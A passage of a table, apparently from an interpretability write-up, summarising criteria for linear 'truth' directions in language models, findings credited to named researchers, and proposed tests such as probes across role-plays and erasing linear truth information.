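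| Constancy over a conversation | Fails on the conversation's own topic, passes on general facts (Lampinen and colleagues) | A probe trained on several role-plays and tested on a new one |
| Additivity with negation | Fails in early layers, much better from the middle layers on (Poulis and colleagues) | Size of the interaction against a noise ceiling; truth, negation and role varied together |
| Reading and changing | Both work, usually best along different directions | Erasing all linear information about truth and checking the model's verdicts |
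| Justified inner product | A covariance-weighted cosine predicts transfer, largely by construction (Ying and colleagues) | The same cosine between truth probes fitted before and after a reversal |
| Right label | Undecided between truth and what the role stands by | Margins split by whether the model still answers correctly |
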